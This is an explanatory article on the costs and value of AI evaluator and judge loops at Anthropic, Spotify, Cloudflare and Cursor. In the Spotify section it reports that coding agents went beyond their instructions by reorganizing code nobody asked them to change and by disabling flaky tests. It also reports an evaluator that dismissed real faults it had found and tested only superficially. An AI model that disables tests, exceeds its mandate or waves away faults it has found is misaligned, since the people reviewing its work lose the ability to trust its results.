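| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 1 | 20,000 | $0.12 | – | 30 s |
| One round | 2 | 42,000 | $0.22 | $0.16 | 40 s |
| Two rounds | 4 | 86,500 | $0.45 | $0.24 | 80 s |
| Three rounds | 6 | 133,500 | $0.68 | $0.32 | 120 s |

Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its processing of text it has seen recently. Here, storing the documents on the first call costs $5 per million tokens, and reusing them on each later call costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal price. Three rounds then cost 2.7 times as much as a single draft, compared with 5.7 times without caching. The table shows the same waiting time with and without caching, though caching tends to shorten it a little.

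The saving depends on how the developer arranges the prompts. The stored text has to match exactly from the first character, so even a timestamp placed before it prevents a match, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The table's figures are for prompts that both start with the documents and put the instructions for each role afterward. If the evaluator's instructions came first, the evaluator would have to store its own copy of the documents, and one round would cost $0.26, more than without caching. The cheapest storage also lasts only five minutes, so a generator that works for an hour between verdicts needs the one-hour version, which costs $8 per million tokens to write.

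Most tasks don't need every round. If 70% of reports pass on the first verdict, 20% on the second and 10% on the third, the average report costs $0.19 and takes 56 seconds, but one user in ten still waits two minutes. For the price of three rounds, the developer could buy five independent drafts. Generating the first draft alone to fill the cache, then the other four in parallel, would take about a minute, but the program would still need a way to choose among the drafts.

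Giving the evaluator tools can cost more than adding a round. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to every request, and an average web page adds about 2,500. An evaluator that opens four pages, one at a time, makes five requests and processes 168,000 input tokens to reach one verdict. Excluding screenshots, which cost extra, that input costs $0.67 without caching and $0.22 with it, nearly as much as two full rounds of the simple loop.

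A single extra false alarm would use up nearly all the money saved by switching to a cheaper evaluator. Claude Haiku 5.5 could read the documents and the draft for about a quarter of a cent per verdict, compared with 2.2 cents for Opus with caching. That saves about 6 cents over three rounds, but one unnecessary revision costs more than 5 cents.

The budget also leaves out the cost of tuning the evaluator. If an engineer spends $2,000 of time on its prompt, that adds 20 cents per report over 10,000 reports, but $20 per report over 100. The team has to repeat some of this work when it changes models. For a task that runs only a few times, tuning may easily cost more than all the model calls.

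### The game maker and the music program

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, the March 2026 post with the museum page experiment, gives the cost of two much larger loops. Each loop built a complete application from a one-sentence prompt. A planner agent expanded the prompt into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator tested it by clicking through it in a browser and checking its database.

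In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each feature, it proposed what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The level editor alone had 27 criteria. After the generator finished a feature, the evaluator graded it and sent it back with detailed feedback if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

The engineer asked for a program to make retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. A single agent using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, received the same one-sentence prompt for comparison.

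| System | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but characters in the games appeared on the screen and didn't respond to the controls. In the other program, the engineer could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform and then got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

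The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on directly. One report described a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles but placed them only at the two ends of the drag. Another described a server that returned an error because it read "reorder" in a web address as an animation frame number. A quick look at the screen wouldn't have revealed the second fault.

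To get reports like these, the engineer first had to stop the evaluator from dismissing real faults it had found, as described earlier. At first it also tested superficially and rarely tried unusual cases, so subtler bugs got through. Even after tuning, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach. The $200 covers only the final run, not this development time.

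The result is hard to generalize from because each system ran only once and the engineer who built the larger one judged both. The planner also asked for 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted, so the comparison doesn't show what the evaluator contributed. The extra $191 would have paid for 21 more single-agent runs. A follow-up message telling the single agent that the controls did nothing might also have fixed the main fault for a few dollars. The post doesn't report a test of either alternative.

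### Removing parts of the system

The engineer then tried to make the system cheaper without making it worse. At first, the engineer removed many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time.

Some parts had already become unnecessary. An earlier system built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to clear the context window regularly and start a new agent from written notes, because the model began to wrap up its work as it neared what it treated as the context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. When Opus 4.6 came out during the simplification work, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into separate features and let the generator build the whole application at once. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately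 and produced an application with fewer features.

The engineer also kept the evaluator, but ran it only after the generator had built the whole application. The engineer tested this version by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
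| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The repairs they led to cost $42.77, or 34%. A team that counts only the evaluator's calls would miss most of this loop's cost.

The repairs seem to have been worth making. The first evaluation found that several central features were display-only. For instance, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

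Anthropic's engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator found significant problems in every part. With Opus 4.6, the generator handled many of the same tasks by itself, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for those tasks, but it still helped with the hardest parts.

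This explanation is plausible, but the model and the system changed at about the same time, and the post gives no scores for the intermediate versions. The two cost tables also describe different applications, so the drop from $200 to $125 doesn't measure what the simplification saved.

### Why Spotify added a judge and then removed it

Spotify has much more experience with a single check. Its coding agent, Honk, makes routine changes across thousands of software components, such as moving them to a new version of Java. Spotify's December 2025 post *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company checks the agent's work before opening a pull request.

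Deterministic checks run first. Software detects the project type and runs the appropriate formatter, build and tests, so the agent needs no information about how these work. It receives only the most relevant error messages, or a very short success message, which saves space in its context window. If a check fails, Honk doesn't open the pull request.

These checks can't detect a change that works but that nobody requested. Some agents reorganized code without being asked or disabled tests that failed intermittently. Spotify therefore added an LLM judge, which ran after the other checks passed and received the original request and the changed lines. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in about half of those cases.

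At these rates, the judge would veto 250 of every 1,000 sessions, and the agent would recover in 125 of those and fail in the other 125. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so it couldn't tell how many of the vetoes were correct. In some recoveries, the agent may have removed a useful change because the judge had wrongly vetoed it.

Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, reported a much larger benefit in an interview for Anthropic's *Office Hours*. Speaking from memory, he said the judge raised the success rate of pull requests from "roughly 20–30%" to 80% in the first versions of Honk.

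The December figures can't account for a rise that big, even if every veto was correct and every recovery produced a good pull request. Of 1,000 sessions, 875 would end in a pull request, and an 80% success rate would make 700 of those good. The judge would be responsible for 125 of the good ones. Without it, 575 of the 1,000 sessions would still have produced good pull requests, a starting rate of 58%. Either the early judge rejected far more sessions, which is likely if the early agents were much worse, or the remembered figure includes other improvements from the same period.

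Spotify had removed the judge by March 2026. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, two Spotify engineers said the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. As models improved, telling the agent in its own prompt to verify its work was enough. Gustavsson similarly attributes the removal to better models and better software around them.

As the generator improves, mistakes make up a larger share of the judge's rejections, so the judge can seem too rigid even if it hasn't changed. This may have happened at Spotify, but neither account gives success rates before and after the judge's removal. Gustavsson says the company's quality measures have stayed level while it works much faster, which is reassuring, but those measures cover far more than Honk.

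Spotify kept and strengthened the deterministic checks. Honk now uploads its changes, starts builds on Spotify's servers (including Mac builds for iPhone software), and opens a pull request only after the builds pass. Automated style rules also give the agent immediate feedback when it uses a pattern the company wants to avoid, according to Spotify's June 2026 post *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*.

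Human reviewers may have taken over some of the judge's work. The June post reports 76% more pull requests to review, and the engineers in London called review the new bottleneck. If Honk still sometimes goes beyond its instructions, a reviewer now has to catch it.

### Automated code review at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has moved in the other direction. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviews engineers' proposed code changes with up to seven specialized agents, covering areas such as security and performance. A coordinator agent then judges their findings. It merges duplicates, drops speculative or minor complaints, and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. When the engineer uploads a fix, the system reviews the change again, using its earlier findings as input. This works like an evaluator-optimizer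 loop in which the generator is an engineer, often with an agent's help.

In the 30 days to April 9, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes, or 2.7 reviews per change. The average review cost $1.19, so the average change cost about $3.25. Half the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 1% took more than 10 minutes. Some engineers cancelled reviews because they thought the program had crashed when the model was still thinking. Printing a message every 30 seconds almost completely solved this.

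Cloudflare reserves its most expensive models for the coordinator, which judges the findings and writes the final comment. These models accounted for about 52% of the cost, so the coordinator cost about as much as producing the findings. To control spending, Cloudflare uses ordinary code to sort changes by size and by whether they touch security-related files. A typo fix gets two agents and costs $0.20 on average, while a large or sensitive change gets the full team and costs $1.68. Caching also reduced spending, with 85.7% of input coming from the cache.

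Engineers can force an approval to ship something urgently, and they did so for only 288 changes, or 0.6%. The false alarm rate may be higher, because the system approves most changes with minor problems anyway, and an engineer may find it easier to satisfy a mistaken complaint than to override it. Cloudflare doesn't report how many real bugs the reviews missed.

The system has since begun checking changes against Cloudflare's written engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that over four months it flagged nearly 230,000 departures from these standards and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. A new agent has applied the same standards to nearly 600 technical designs before anyone started building them.

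Cloudflare also moved some of the checking from models to ordinary code. Engineers had complained about waiting several minutes for a review, then waiting again after each fix. For rules that can be checked mechanically, Cloudflare now provides linters that report problems in milliseconds.

### Reviews that check their own findings

Anthropic sells a slower and more expensive review service. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents look for different kinds of bugs, and a verification step then tests each suspected bug against the code's actual behavior. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, roughly 13 to 21 times as much as Cloudflare's. A team that reviews after every upload pays for each review, so at Cloudflare's average of 2.7 reviews per change, it would pay $41 to $68 per change.

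Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure probably understates the false alarms, because an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not mark it. The system had findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, compared with 31% of those under 50 lines.

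The manual also suggests telling the reviewer to report only important problems after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". Unlike Cloudflare's system, Code Review can't block a change.

The company behind the Cursor code editor replaced the structure of its code reviewer, Bugbot. According to Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot*, the version launched in July 2025 examined each change eight times, with the files in a different order each time, and discarded bugs that only one pass had found. A separate validator model then looked for false alarms. That autumn, Cursor switched to an agent that decides what to investigate, which brought the largest gains of the 40 major experiments Kaplan counts.

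Cursor measures Bugbot by its resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the developer fixes before merging the change. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* reports a rate of 78% on public projects by April. A model decides whether each bug counts as fixed. Kaplan's team checked its decisions with the developers and found them nearly always right. The rate does not account for bugs that Bugbot missed.

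After Cursor replaced a fixed series of votes with one agent, Kaplan still planned to let Bugbot run code to confirm its own bug reports, which would give it better evidence than another vote. In June, Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (2026) reported that Bugbot was also finding 10% more bugs and that 90% of reviews took less than three minutes.

Two papers suggest other ways to reduce the cost. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewer in which ordinary code chooses the files and rules, and tools return a limited amount of text. The reviewer used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens than Claude Code and scored higher on accuracy. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 pull requests written by agents. Reviewers took more steps and used more tokens per step on poorly structured code, without finding more problems.

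### Whether better models make checks unnecessary

Better models have made some checks unnecessary. Spotify's judge mainly corrected a bad habit that has become less common. Feature-by-feature grading in Anthropic's system compensated for a generator that went off track on long tasks, and Opus 4.6 needed it less. Instructions to models have also been getting shorter. In July 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%.

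Most of the checks that survived provide information that a better generator would still lack. The code alone doesn't show whether the iPhone version builds, or that Cloudflare decided last month to require a particular format. Such checks may also become more important as models improve, because agents produce more work for people to review. Anthropic introduced Code Review after code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year.

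People also give better models harder tasks. After Opus 4.6 had made the evaluator unnecessary for simpler features, the engineer asked for a complete music studio, and the evaluator again found missing features. If tasks keep getting harder as fast as models improve, evaluators will always be useful for something, though what they are useful for will change. But many companies need the same support email this year as last year, and for them a check that was once worth its cost may become a waste of money.

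None of these companies published a comparison of the same tasks run with and without the check after a model upgrade, which would settle the question for its own system. A cheaper alternative is to keep the judge running for a few weeks but ignore its verdicts, and have people review a sample of the changes it would have vetoed. At Spotify's veto rate, 1,000 sessions would produce about 250 such changes. If most of the sample is fine, the team can switch the judge off.
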